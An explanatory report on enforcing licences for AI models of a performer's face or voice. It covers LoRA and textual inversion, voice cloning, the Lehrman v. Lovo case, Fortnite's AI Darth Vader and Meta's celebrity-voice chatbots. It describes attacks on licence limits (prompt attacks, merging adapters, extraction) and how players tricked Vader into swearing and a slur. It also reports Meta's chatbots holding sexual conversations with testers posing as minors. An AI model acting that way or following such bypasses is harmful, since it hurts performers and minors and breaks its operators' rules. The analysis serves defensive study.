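# Enforcing use limits on licensed AI models of a person's face or voice

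## What the licences restrict and where the limits can be enforced

A likeness model is a generative AI model, or an add-on to one, that reproduces a particular person's face, body or voice. Performers license such models to studios, advertisers and game companies, often under scope-limited licences, which permit only named purposes, media, periods or users. *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) describes a well-known licence of this kind, under which the actor Bruce Willis let a company called Deepcake build a digital double of him for a single advertisement for a Russian telecommunications firm.

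The technology used to make that advertisement could also make a second one, or a feature film, unless something enforces the licence. Possible methods include contract clauses, filtered servers, edited weights, cryptographic keys and hidden marks in the output. How well they work depends on who wants to break the licence and what that person has access to. It also depends on the kind of limit, because the model's output doesn't always show whether a limit has been broken.

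An actor might license a model of her voice and face to a studio for the dialogue of one video game, and rule out advertising, politics and sexual content. These terms would not be unusual. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has an agreement with game companies until October 2028 that covers AI voices speaking new lines and digital bodies acting in new scripted scenes. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the employer has to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use and disclose whether the replica will generate speech live, as a chatbot does. For most uses, the employer cannot get consent for future games when hiring the performer.

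### How a likeness model is made

Developers rarely train a likeness model from scratch. They start from a base model, a general image, video or speech model that can already draw faces or pronounce sentences, and add one person to it. For images a common add-on is the LoRA adapter, named after the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network consists largely of matrices of numbers, its weights, and each layer multiplies its input by one of these matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number. Hu and colleagues freeze the original matrix and learn a small correction to it. In the form that image software uses, this is

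$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen base matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W$ is the matrix the adapted model uses. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so their product has the same shape as $W_0$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the correction applies. (Hu and colleagues scale by $\alpha/r$, with $\alpha$ constant; people generating images treat $\alpha$ as a dial.)

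A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a typical image adapter as about 100 MB, compared with more than 5 GB for many full models. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Training on photographs of the actor then adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the generated face resembles hers.

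The correction $BA$ is added to the base weights $W_0$, which matters for licensing because corrections can then be swapped or combined. As Hu and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the matrices can subtract $BA$ to recover the base model and then add a different correction. The holder can also add two at once, $W_0 + \alpha_1 B_1A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2A_2$, to put the actor's face and, say, a painting style into the same picture. This is called merging, and it is a common feature of image software. It becomes an attack when the second adapter supplies material that the actor excluded.

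Textual inversion leaves even the weights alone. An image model converts each piece of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before it draws anything. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, searched for a new vector to stand for one particular subject, using three to five pictures and a placeholder word, $S_*$. Their search relies on denoising, the task on which these models train in the first place. The procedure adds random noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise with the help of a prompt such as "A photo of $S_*$", and adjusts the vector to shrink the error:

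$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here, $v_*$ is the learned vector, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $z_t$ is the compressed picture with noise added up to step $t$. The prompt $y$ contains the placeholder, so its encoding $c_\theta(y)$ depends on $v$. The model's prediction is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, prompts, noise and steps. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The resulting file is about 30 KB for one version of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

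A file that small cannot store many scenes, but it doesn't need to, because the base model supplies the settings and styles. Gal and colleagues found that the frozen model could put a learned subject into settings and styles absent from the example pictures. Supplying only sober headshots therefore gives an actor very little protection.

Voices have become even easier to copy. Azzuni and El Saddik's *Voice Cloning* (2025) defines voice cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, and sorts the methods largely by how much audio each needs. Speaker adaptation fine-tunes the system on recordings of the person. Few-shot cloning does the same with a few seconds to five minutes of audio. Zero-shot cloning involves no training on the person. A speaker encoder converts a short clip into numbers that describe the voice, and the system then reads out any text in that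 voice.

*MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a system that turns a clip of any length into a fixed-size vector, which guides the generated speech. With more recordings, a user can refine the vector without changing the model, roughly as textual inversion does for images. MiniMax, the company that built the system, used a speaker-recognition model to score how similar two clips sound. In Chinese, its zero-shot clones scored 0.783 against the reference clip, while a real second recording of the same speaker scored 0.750. In English, the clones scored 0.692, below the real recording's 0.730.

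A clone that outscores the real speaker should raise some suspicion about the score. Part of the explanation is probably that such measures also reward copying the room and the microphone. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports the best similarity scores in its comparison for a model that imitates the acoustic quirks of the reference clip as well as the speaker, at the price of more wrong words. (That work builds cloning into models that generate sound and video together, so the actor's face and voice need not remain separate files.)

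Even with that discount, cloning a voice clearly takes less recorded speech than it used to. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes fine-tuning two systems on one to three hours of each speaker because they struggled to match a voice from a single clip. Newer systems did far better. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning from three seconds of audio, and its developers released the models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify them. In independent tests by Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Benchmark* found the system ahead of its rivals on intelligibility and pitch register but behind on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. An actor's delivery is therefore still harder to copy than her timbre, but a stranger may not need the licensed model to imitate her voice, since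 free software and a recording of one permitted line can already produce a partial likeness.

### Limits on content and limits on context

One way to sort the actor's exclusions is by whether a stranger could recognise a violation from the output alone. Nudity is usually visible in the picture, and a banned word appears in the prompt or the audio. Developers can train models to respect limits like these because they can assemble examples. Wu and colleagues built such a limit into a textual inversion by training its new word so that combining it with listed terms such as "naked" or "on fire" gives an unrelated picture, while other prompts work as usual.

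The licence's central term limits the model to one game, but the prompt and audio don't show whether a use complies. Suppose the model speaks the line "They have lied to this city for years, and tonight it ends." The same prompt and audio could be used for the game's rebel leader, a campaign advertisement or a different game.

A model computes an output $y = f_\theta(p, \epsilon)$ from a prompt $p$ and random noise $\epsilon$. Whether a use is permitted depends on $y$ and on the context $c$, which consists of the client, the territory, the date and the purpose. If two uses share $p$ and $\epsilon$ and differ only in $c$, they produce the same output whatever the weights $\theta$ are, so no change to the weights can allow one and block the other. A developer could make users state the context in the prompt, but the restriction would then only work if users told the truth.

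Real licences make permission depend on the context in which a replica is used. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), a bulletin on independent games, requires new consent for each different project or medium. The Joint Policy Committee (2025), the advertising industry's bargaining body, explains that producers of commercials may obtain consent to reuse a replica in advertisements for which they have not yet hired the performer. Those advertisements must be for the same advertiser and product line, and their production must start within the original commercial's maximum period of use. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), which covers voice replicas on a platform called Narrativ, suspends new uses during a strike under that contract, so permission can lapse even if the model, client and script stay the same.

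The actor's other two exclusions fall in between. A filter might catch a soft-drink logo or a candidate's name, but it would let the rebel's speech through and wrongly block a game whose plot is about an election.

Some limits apply to how a voice is made, regardless of how it sounds. The *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2026), a contract attachment from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), forbids blending a performer's voice into a composite even if nobody could recognise the performer in the result. If the performer is unrecognisable, listening to the composite won't reveal the breach.

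### Points of control

Someone who wants to enforce a licence can act in five places, and most of them do only part of the job.

| Point of control | Effect on misuse | Limits it can cover | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Punishes; reporting duties help to detect | Anything the parties can write down | Infringers who never signed, or whom nobody can identify |
| Hosted service | Prevents and detects | Visible content, plus whatever the operator knows about the customer | Once outputs, or the weights, leave the service |
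| Weights (edits, unlearning, keys) | Prevents | Visible content; with a key, also who can run the model | When the holder retrains the model, merges it or copies the key |
| Output marks (watermarks) | Detect | The source of an output; a person still has to judge the purpose | When someone strips the mark or builds a copy without it |
| Distribution platform | Prevents some spread; detects | Files and posts that pass through it | On other platforms and in private exchange |

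Contractual limits have the widest reach but are the slowest to enforce. SAG-AFTRA explains that if a party breaches the Narrativ terms, claims can follow for compensation, penalties and fees, but these come only after the misuse. Someone also has to notice the misuse, and SAG-AFTRA concedes in its bulletin on independent games that third parties have no technology to track replica use automatically. The contract therefore requires the employer, after release, to give the performer a full description of how it used the replica. Under the main video game agreement, Frankfurt Kurnit reports, a usage report is due within 90 days of release.

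Enforcing a limit through contract also requires that the contract state the limit. Preminger and Kugler stress that a licensee is liable for infringing the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name and likeness, only when it exceeds the scope of the licence. Standard clauses can be so broad ("throughout the universe in perpetuity") that few uses fall outside them. Preminger and Kugler propose that courts treat digital replicas as outside any general likeness clause unless the parties negotiate a separate licence. A 2024 Illinois statute partly achieves this.

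With hosted access, the operator keeps the model's weights, and customers send requests that the operator can filter, log or refuse. This lets the operator check some of the context in which a replica is used. Narrativ may offer a performer's voice for audio-only advertisements on its own platform, and it must obtain the performer's consent for every brand. The speech model has no information about the brand, but Narrativ does because it knows its customer. When a performer ends the licence, Narrativ must delete the replica and the recordings used to make it, which is realistic only if the files never left the company. Once an advertisement leaves the platform, the operator cannot see where it plays or whether someone reuses it.

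### The attacks and the people in a position to try them

In a prompt attack, someone words or chooses inputs so that the model produces what its restrictions were meant to block. The attacker needs only the ability to send requests, which every customer of a hosted service has. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which specially constructed prompts made image models produce concepts that developers had supposedly erased. A user can break a context-dependent limit without any attack, because an ordinary prompt for an ordinary line is enough.

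Retraining and merging require downloadable weights, meaning files that the user holds and can run or change without the owner's involvement. A person running an image model at home can also switch off its safety checker and, as Wu and colleagues note, swap a cleaned base model for an uncleaned one. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a restriction survives further training or editing by someone who holds the weights. Test results depend heavily on the test conditions. LoRAShield, for instance, assumes an attacker who has full control of the protected adapter but doesn't have the unprotected original. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

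Extraction means building a copy of a model's ability from its outputs, without its weights. The attacker needs enough good samples, but cloning can take only a few. A textual inversion can be made from three to five pictures, and a passable voice from seconds of audio. The finished game would supply both the pictures and the audio. Editing the licensed model's weights does not affect the copy, which has its own weights.

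An outsider who obtains a leaked model file has the weights but has signed no contract, and the studio has no log of how they use it. Security duties make such leaks less likely. Narrativ has to take "commercially reasonable" precautions and report any theft promptly, and NAVA's rider calls for clients to make good-faith efforts to prevent unauthorised access. If the file does leak, the actor has to rely on the right of publicity and similar laws against the outsider, and can do so only if she can find them.

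In the running example, the licensee's customer is the player, and where the studio runs the model may matter more to the actor than many of the terms in her contract. If the game's characters speak live through the studio's server, the player can try prompt attacks and record the replies, under terms agreed with the studio and not with the actor. If the studio ships the model inside the game to run on the player's machine, the player has the weights, and every attack on this list becomes possible.

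A licensee can exceed the licence without an attack because it already has the model and the right to run it. A studio could, for example, generate one more line for a trailer or a sequel. Contract works best in this case because the actor knows who signed and what they agreed to, but the studio holds the evidence and she relies on its own reports to see it. The studio may also be sold. SAG-AFTRA's position on independent games is that a buyer takes on the obligations along with the replica and must ask the performer again before any future use.

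## The Lovo lawsuit over voices recorded for research

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, filed in May 2024 in the federal court in Manhattan, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accuse Lovo of breaking a limit that existed only in chat messages. Lovo sold a subscription service, later called Genny, that reads out customers' text in synthetic voices. Nothing technical tied the actors' recordings to the agreed purpose, so the case shows what a written limit can achieve without technical enforcement.

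Lovo filed for bankruptcy before any trial, so most of what follows about its conduct is allegation. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss the suit. At that stage a court assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so a claim that survives can proceed but has not been proven.

### From test recordings to "Kyle Snow"

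Lovo found both actors on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. A user called "tomlsg" approached Sage in October 2019. When she asked what the recordings were for, he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and "will not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that they would not be broadcast, and he repeated the answer. She delivered the recordings and received $400. The actors allege that tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

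Only Lehrman received a promise about research. In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, told him that the company wanted recordings for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project, and asked whether the client might rearrange them for another use. The user reassured him on both points. Lehrman then delivered 104 recordings for $1,200, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (Lehrman and Sage, 2025).

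The actors say they found out by chance in July 2023, when they listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and part of the narration was in a voice that sounded exactly like Lehrman's. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. The actors found the voice for sale on Lovo's website as "Kyle Snow", and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". They allege that Kyle Snow was the service's default voice from 2021 to September 2023, and that Lovo had played one of Sage's real recordings alongside the cloned version in a pitch to investors.

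According to the actors, after their lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023, it replied that it had created two "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings, that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors dispute the removal. Lovo's reply, as they describe it, didn't deny using the recordings, so the argument was mostly about what it had permission to do with them. By then, Lovo had had Lehrman's recordings for more than three years.

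### The claims that survived

Lovo first argued that the chats had not created an enforceable contract. New York's Statute of Frauds requires a written, signed record of any agreement that the parties cannot complete within a year. The actors replied that their agreements were about delivering recordings, which took days. Oetken agreed with Lovo that the statute applied, because a restriction on use with no end date continues indefinitely. But he held that online messages can be the written record and that a screen name can count as a signature. The messages described the recordings, the price and the restrictions, which was enough for the claim to go forward.

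Fiverr's standard terms weakened the actors' case. Buyers of voice-over work get "basic rights", which let them use a recording forever and for any purpose except commercials and broadcast advertising spots. Wider rights cost extra, and Lovo conceded that it hadn't bought them. It argued that the basic rights already covered training a model. On the wording alone, that is a reasonable argument, because training a model is not a commercial. Oetken let the claim proceed because the actors had plausibly alleged that the chats overrode the standard terms, which made their follow-up questions important. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, read the ruling as a warning to companies about "not contracting properly with people you don't employ".

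The actors' publicity claim relies on sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which require a company to get a living person's written consent before using their name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that, because the state legislature had recently added protection for digital replicas of the dead, the law did not cover replicas of the living. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a person's "portrait", and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. He also found that Lovo could not avoid the claim by giving the voices invented names.

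A publicity claim in New York expires one year after first publication, even if the victim hasn't noticed, and Lovo had published some of the material long before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim proceed because he thought each new clip Genny produced in the actors' voices could plausibly count as a new publication. That reasoning probably wouldn't help an actor whose replica speaks one unauthorised line in a single trailer if she first hears it fourteen months after release.

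The consumer-protection claim also went forward. Lovo had promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to everything they generated. If the actors were right, Lovo couldn't give those rights, and subscribers who used the voices commercially might be liable under the publicity law.

In copyright, the actors did less well. Sage kept her claim over the use of her actual recording in promotional presentations. Oetken dismissed the claim that training Genny had infringed copyright, because the complaint never explained what training involves, but he let the actors try again. The remaining claims failed:

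| Claim | Why Oetken dismissed it |
|---|---|
| False association (the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute) | The actors sold their voices as a service; they had not shown that the voices worked as a brand |
| False advertising (Lanham Act) | Lovo marketed the voices as clones, and a false claim to hold a licence falls outside this statute |
| Copyright infringement by the clones' output | Copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds and leaves others free to imitate them |
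| Contributory infringement by supplying the clones | The actors gave no facts showing that a customer had copied the original recordings |
| Fraud | A false promise about future use is a breach of contract, and the actors had not shown an out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | The state's publicity statute replaces such claims |

Oetken based the trademark ruling partly on a concern that, if a voice alone were a trademark, an established actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like her. The fraud ruling is worse for licensors. Even if Lovo never intended to keep its promise, that adds little to the actors' case under New York law, because a buyer who lies about how it will use a recording has only broken a contract, as has a buyer who later changes its mind.

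### A narrow permission as a defence

The actors filed a new version of the training claim in July 2025. They alleged that Lovo turned their recordings into spectrograms, which chart a sound's energy at each frequency over time. They also alleged that Lovo then trained a separate neural network for each voice and went back to the original recordings at every update.

Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues, among other things, that a chart of a sound is not a copy of the sound. It also addresses fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. One factor in fair use is harm to the market for the original work. Lovo argued that, on the actors' own account, there was no such market, because they had made the recordings for internal or academic use and from Lovo's scripts. On that reasoning, the tighter the limits a performer sets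 on a recording, the weaker her copyright claim when someone ignores them.

Lehrman and Sage answered that the recordings and the clones served the same purpose, commercial voice work, and that customers were using the clones to avoid hiring them. The second point is persuasive, but the first fits awkwardly with their contract claim, which depends on the recordings *not* being for commercial use. The bankruptcy came before Oetken was due to hear the motion in June 2026.

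### Laws on how a licence must describe a replica

Neither the chats nor Fiverr's terms mentioned a voice clone, so Lovo could argue about what the actors had allowed. California's AB 2602 (Labor Code section 927) and a New York counterpart (General Obligations Law section 5-302), which both took effect on January 1, 2025, try to stop vague wording from being read as permission for a replica.

Both laws cover contracts for personal or professional services. They strike down a replica clause only if it allows a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union agreement covering them. An actor whose lawyer negotiated the replica rights can therefore still sign away the rights to her voice in broad terms.

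Neither law would have governed the Lovo recordings or the use of the clones before 2025, since both cover only new performances from that year on. On similar facts today, they could help defeat the argument that a freelancer agreed to a clone by accepting a website's "any purpose" clause. But they would not make a buyer keep to the contract's description of the intended use. Lehrman already had the kind of fairly specific description the laws require, "academic research purposes only", and he alleges that Lovo ignored it.

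The NO FAKES bill in the US Congress goes further. The version reintroduced in April 2025 would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A living person's licence would need to be in a signed document that describes the uses reasonably specifically, and could last at most ten years, though union agreements could set different terms. People could also enforce the right against those who had signed no agreement, including companies whose products are primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas. This version will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the congressional term ends on January 3, 2027.

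### Customers, copies and court orders

If Lehrman and Sage had won their contract claim, damages would usually have been the amount needed to put them where they would have been if Lovo had kept its word. That might be the fee for a commercial licence or the value of the work they lost to their own voice clones. Separately, section 51 of the publicity law lets a court order a company to stop using a voice, and lets a jury award extra damages if the company knowingly misused it.

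Such an order works well against a company like Lovo. Customers generated speech through its service, so a single order against Lovo could have ended every customer's access to the Kyle Snow voice. If Lovo had sold the voice as a file that customers ran on their own computers, the same order would have stopped new sales but left existing copies working.

Even with a hosted service, an order comes too late to stop the clips that customers have already made. Lehrman and Sage cite Lovo's claim that its customers had created more than seven million voice-overs by January 2023. Nobody outside the company knows how many used the two clones. The actors allege that the number of projects with Lehrman's voice "could easily run into the hundreds of thousands", an estimate based largely on his voice having been the default. Lovo called the voices unpopular, and its usage records might have shown how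 often customers used them.

The makers of those clips never promised Lehrman anything, and the podcast's producers had paid for a subscription that supposedly included commercial rights. To sue customers like these, he would have to use the publicity law, which Oetken thought could apply to them. The law covers advertising and trade in New York but exempts news and matters of public interest, so it might well not cover a podcast about a labour dispute. Lehrman would also have to find each customer and sue them separately.

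### What happens to a voice when its holder is liquidated

On May 27, 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-supervised trustee sells a company's property to pay its creditors. Oetken suspended the lawsuit the next day. The case was already well advanced, with a May 5 deadline for gathering factual evidence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation.

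Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure is very unlikely to include a realistic estimate of what Lovo would owe if it lost this lawsuit, in which the actors hoped to represent everyone whose voice the company had used without permission. If the actors won and the assets were split among a thousand performers, each would receive about $245 before any costs.

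Creditors may have less than that to share. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the case is listed as "no-asset", which means creditors should expect little or nothing. Lehrman and Sage can still ask the bankruptcy court to let their lawsuit continue, or press their claims there as creditors. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's page for the judge in charge of the bankruptcy, *Honorable Lisa G. Beckerman*, lists no Lovo hearing on its calendar for November 27 to December 10, 2026.

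It is unclear what happened to the Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman models or the recordings used to make them. A trustee can sell files and equipment even though it is disputed whether copyright protects a model's weights. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the automatic stay bars anyone from acting to take possession or control of the estate's property. If the models belong to the estate, an actor who wants them deleted would probably have to ask the bankruptcy court. The trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, which deleting a saleable model would not do. A contract that required deletion might not help the performer much, since they could end up with a claim for money against a company that has very little.

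A buyer of the files would have made no promise to Lehrman on Fiverr. It would still need his written consent to use his voice commercially in New York, so a careful buyer might leave the two clones out of the deal, but one that was careless or based abroad might include them. The recordings matter as much as the models, because newer software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and Lovo had 104 of Lehrman's files.

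A company can also sell voice-cloning technology without going bankrupt. Weights.gg, a voice-cloning startup, announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down its services. DT Next's *OpenAI snaps up firm that makes tools to clone people's voice* reports that OpenAI bought its staff and intellectual property on undisclosed terms. A performer can't assume that her voice has been deleted when a cloning service closes.

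## Licensed likenesses in hosted services at Fortnite, Meta and Sora

Lovo ran its voices on its own servers but, according to the actors, did nothing to keep their use within the terms agreed on Fiverr. Epic Games, Meta and OpenAI also hosted services that generated real people's voices or faces under some form of permission, but each company built in limits, such as written instructions to the model, filters, and settings that the person whose likeness was used could change. Users never had the model weights, so they could do little except vary their prompts, but prompts alone got Fortnite's Darth Vader to swear within ninety minutes of his release.

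A host can filter and log requests, patch the service for everyone at once, and withdraw a likeness altogether. But these powers help a performer only if the host learns of a breach and wants to end it, and the three companies differed considerably in both respects.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a conversational Darth Vader to Fortnite, its online shooting game. Players who beat him in a duel could recruit him to their team and talk to him by pressing a button. James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had died in 2024, and Epic thanked his estate for making the feature possible in its announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). The announcement also names the two AI models used: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that wrote each reply, and ElevenLabs's Flash v2.5, a text-to-speech model that spoke it in a copy of Jones's voice.

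The family's statement, which Disney also published, gives the purpose as letting old and new fans enjoy the character, but lists no forbidden uses. More is known about Epic's working limits, because somebody found the language model's instructions in the game's code. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* prints some of them. The model was never to use romantic or sexual language, discuss real-world politics or religion, claim to be human, or say or repeat any offensive word. It was also to avoid prompt injection, in which a user slips new instructions into the conversation. Epic said it had built filters as well, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, and Gemini has safety settings that a customer can adjust.

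The instructions governed the text. If $u$ is what the player says, $s$ is Epic's list of instructions, $T$ is the language model and $V$ is the voice model, then the audio is

$$a = V(T(s, u))$$

Gemini, the language model, receives the player's words together with Epic's instructions and writes a reply. The voice model receives only that reply and reads it aloud. Training makes Gemini likely to follow Epic's instructions when the player's words conflict with them, but doesn't guarantee it. A player could therefore hear a particular word in Jones's voice by getting Gemini to write it, as long as no filter caught it.

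A streamer called Loserfruit got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to repeat a vulgarity by swearing at him while asking what he ate. He quoted the word before telling her that such vulgarity did not become her. Another player got him to say a homophobic slur by asking about slang. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025) also mentions evidence that the character would fall for joke names that look harmless in writing but sound obscene when spoken. A filter that checks text can easily miss these names.

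In the clip that people shared, Jones's voice pronounced a rude word, and it made little difference that Vader said it while reprimanding Loserfruit. The reprimand works as dialogue, since a stern character like Vader might well repeat a rude word to condemn it. But for a licensed voice, a crude list of banned words between the two models would probably have worked better than an instruction that the language model had to interpret.

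A swearword filter would not have blocked another clip that spread the same day. In it, Vader stood near a Jeep that appeared in the game under an official licence and called the Force "a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler". An actor whose licence excludes advertising might object to her voice discussing a named car at all, and she would have more reason to object if the line had praised it. Whether such a line counts as an advertisement depends partly on who paid for the car to be there, which a filter cannot determine from the dialogue.

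Epic fixed the problems quickly. PC Gamer reports that the feature went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, the swearing clip was circulating by 8:30, and the slur followed about 40 minutes later. At 11:19 Epic announced that it had pushed a hotfix, a change made while the game is running, and that "this shouldn't happen again". GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports a statement in which Epic said it made the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. The slur needed a separate fix, and Game File reports Epic's explanation that Vader had been responding to a prompt about carcinogens and would no longer respond that way.

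The fixes were fast in large part because the voice model was hosted. A studio that had shipped it to players' machines would have had to wait for players to install an update, and they could have kept the version that swore instead. Each fix came only after the problem had produced a clip, and the clips stayed online.

Epic's penalty for players who kept trying to break the rules was light. Vader would leave the team, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to him. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* describes the menu players could use to report what he said.

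However, Disney said that Epic did not store the audio or transcripts of these conversations, which meant giving up one of the main advantages of hosting. That is sensible for a game with so many young players, but it leaves Jones's family without a full record of what has been said in his voice. They would have to rely largely on player reports and clips people chose to post.

On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) accuses the company of using AI voices to replace union work on Fortnite without giving notice or a chance to bargain. The charge did not concern the AI Vader's swearing. In its public statement, the union welcomed the right of members' estates to control digital replicas and spoke up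 for the performers who used to imitate Vader's voice in games.

Epic has kept the two-model design. In April 2026 it began testing a tool that lets people who build their own Fortnite games create talking characters, again with Gemini writing the replies and ElevenLabs speaking them. The creator now writes the character's instructions $s$, so the creator may be the one trying to get around the limits. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes additional safety layers and new rules that forbid creators from building a romantic companion or a character designed to bypass the restrictions. The penalties go up to a ban on the creator's account, which is much harsher than losing Vader for one session. At the time of the announcement, creators could test these characters but not yet publish them to players.

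### Celebrity voices on Meta AI

Meta wanted famous voices for Meta AI, the general assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported that the company was offering actors millions of dollars and that talks kept stalling over scope. Meta sought many uses over a fixed term, and the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits. Meta's proposed contract covered those three apps, Messenger and augmented-reality glasses, according to TheWrap's *Meta Offers Millions to Awkwafina, Judi Dench, Keegan-Michael Key*. Awkwafina, Judi Dench, Keegan-Michael Key, John Cena and Kristen Bell eventually signed.

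Such a licence is much harder to enforce than one for a single game character, because a general assistant will talk about almost anything and the licensed voice reads out whatever the assistant writes. The actors' contracts did restrict sexual use of their voices (Nusca 2025, *Meta changes AI chatbots*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had also assured the actors it would put safeguards in place against such use (cited in Jackson 2025, *Meta’s AI Chatbots Using Celebrities’ Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters*).

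The Journal began testing the assistant after learning that Meta's own staff were worried about these safeguards. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of them in the celebrity voices. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. Heise's *Meta AI* adds that the Journal also used an account set up for a young person, to which Meta was supposed to apply stricter rules. The chatbots still engaged in sexual conversations with the supposed minors, including in the voices of Cena and Bell.

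A test in which reporters deliberately push a chatbot can show that a safeguard fails under modest pressure, but it cannot measure how often ordinary users get the same result. A Meta employee described similar failures in an internal note quoted by the Journal, writing that there were multiple examples in which the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even after the user had given their age as 13.

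The chatbot also seems to have had the information it needed to refuse, since Jackson describes an exchange in which it appeared to acknowledge that the scenario was illegal. The Journal's reporting suggests that the rules themselves were part of the problem. People familiar with the decision told the paper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed to loosen the chatbots' restrictions, including by exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. Meta's rules for its assistant had therefore moved away from the assurance that, by the Journal's account, it had given the actors. Meta had relaxed the limit itself to make its product more engaging, whereas Fortnite's players had to get round Epic's instructions.

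Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors* reports that the assistant also used Bell's voice for romantic role-play as Princess Anna, whom she plays in Disney's film *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised such use of its characters and demanded that Meta stop. Bell could license her voice, but not Anna, because Disney owns the character. A language model trained on text about an actor's films can write in the manner of any of her roles, and hearing those replies in her real voice brings them close to the character. An actor who licenses her voice to a general assistant may therefore want the contract to exclude her past roles as well as the subjects she dislikes.

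Meta did not deny the chatbots' behaviour. A spokesperson called the Journal's use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but said the company had taken extra measures against people willing to spend hours manipulating it. During the Journal's investigation, Meta sharply limited the assistant's ability to hold explicit audio conversations in the licensed voices and stopped sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors. The article appeared on Saturday, April 26, 2025. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports, based on tests of several accounts registered to minors, that by the following Tuesday such accounts could no longer open AI Studio, where users make their own chatbots. Jackson reports that the Journal still considered the new safeguards fairly easy to bypass.

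Meta had announced the voices in September 2024, so the explicit audio may have been available for as long as seven months. Meta could presumably have patched its service as quickly as Epic did. But Fortnite's players found problems in front of an audience and posted them at once, while conversations with Meta AI are private, so an actor could not hear what her voice was being used to say. Employees who had noticed the problem reportedly raised it internally, and Meta changed the celebrity voices only after a newspaper began asking questions.

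### What the 0.02% figure measures

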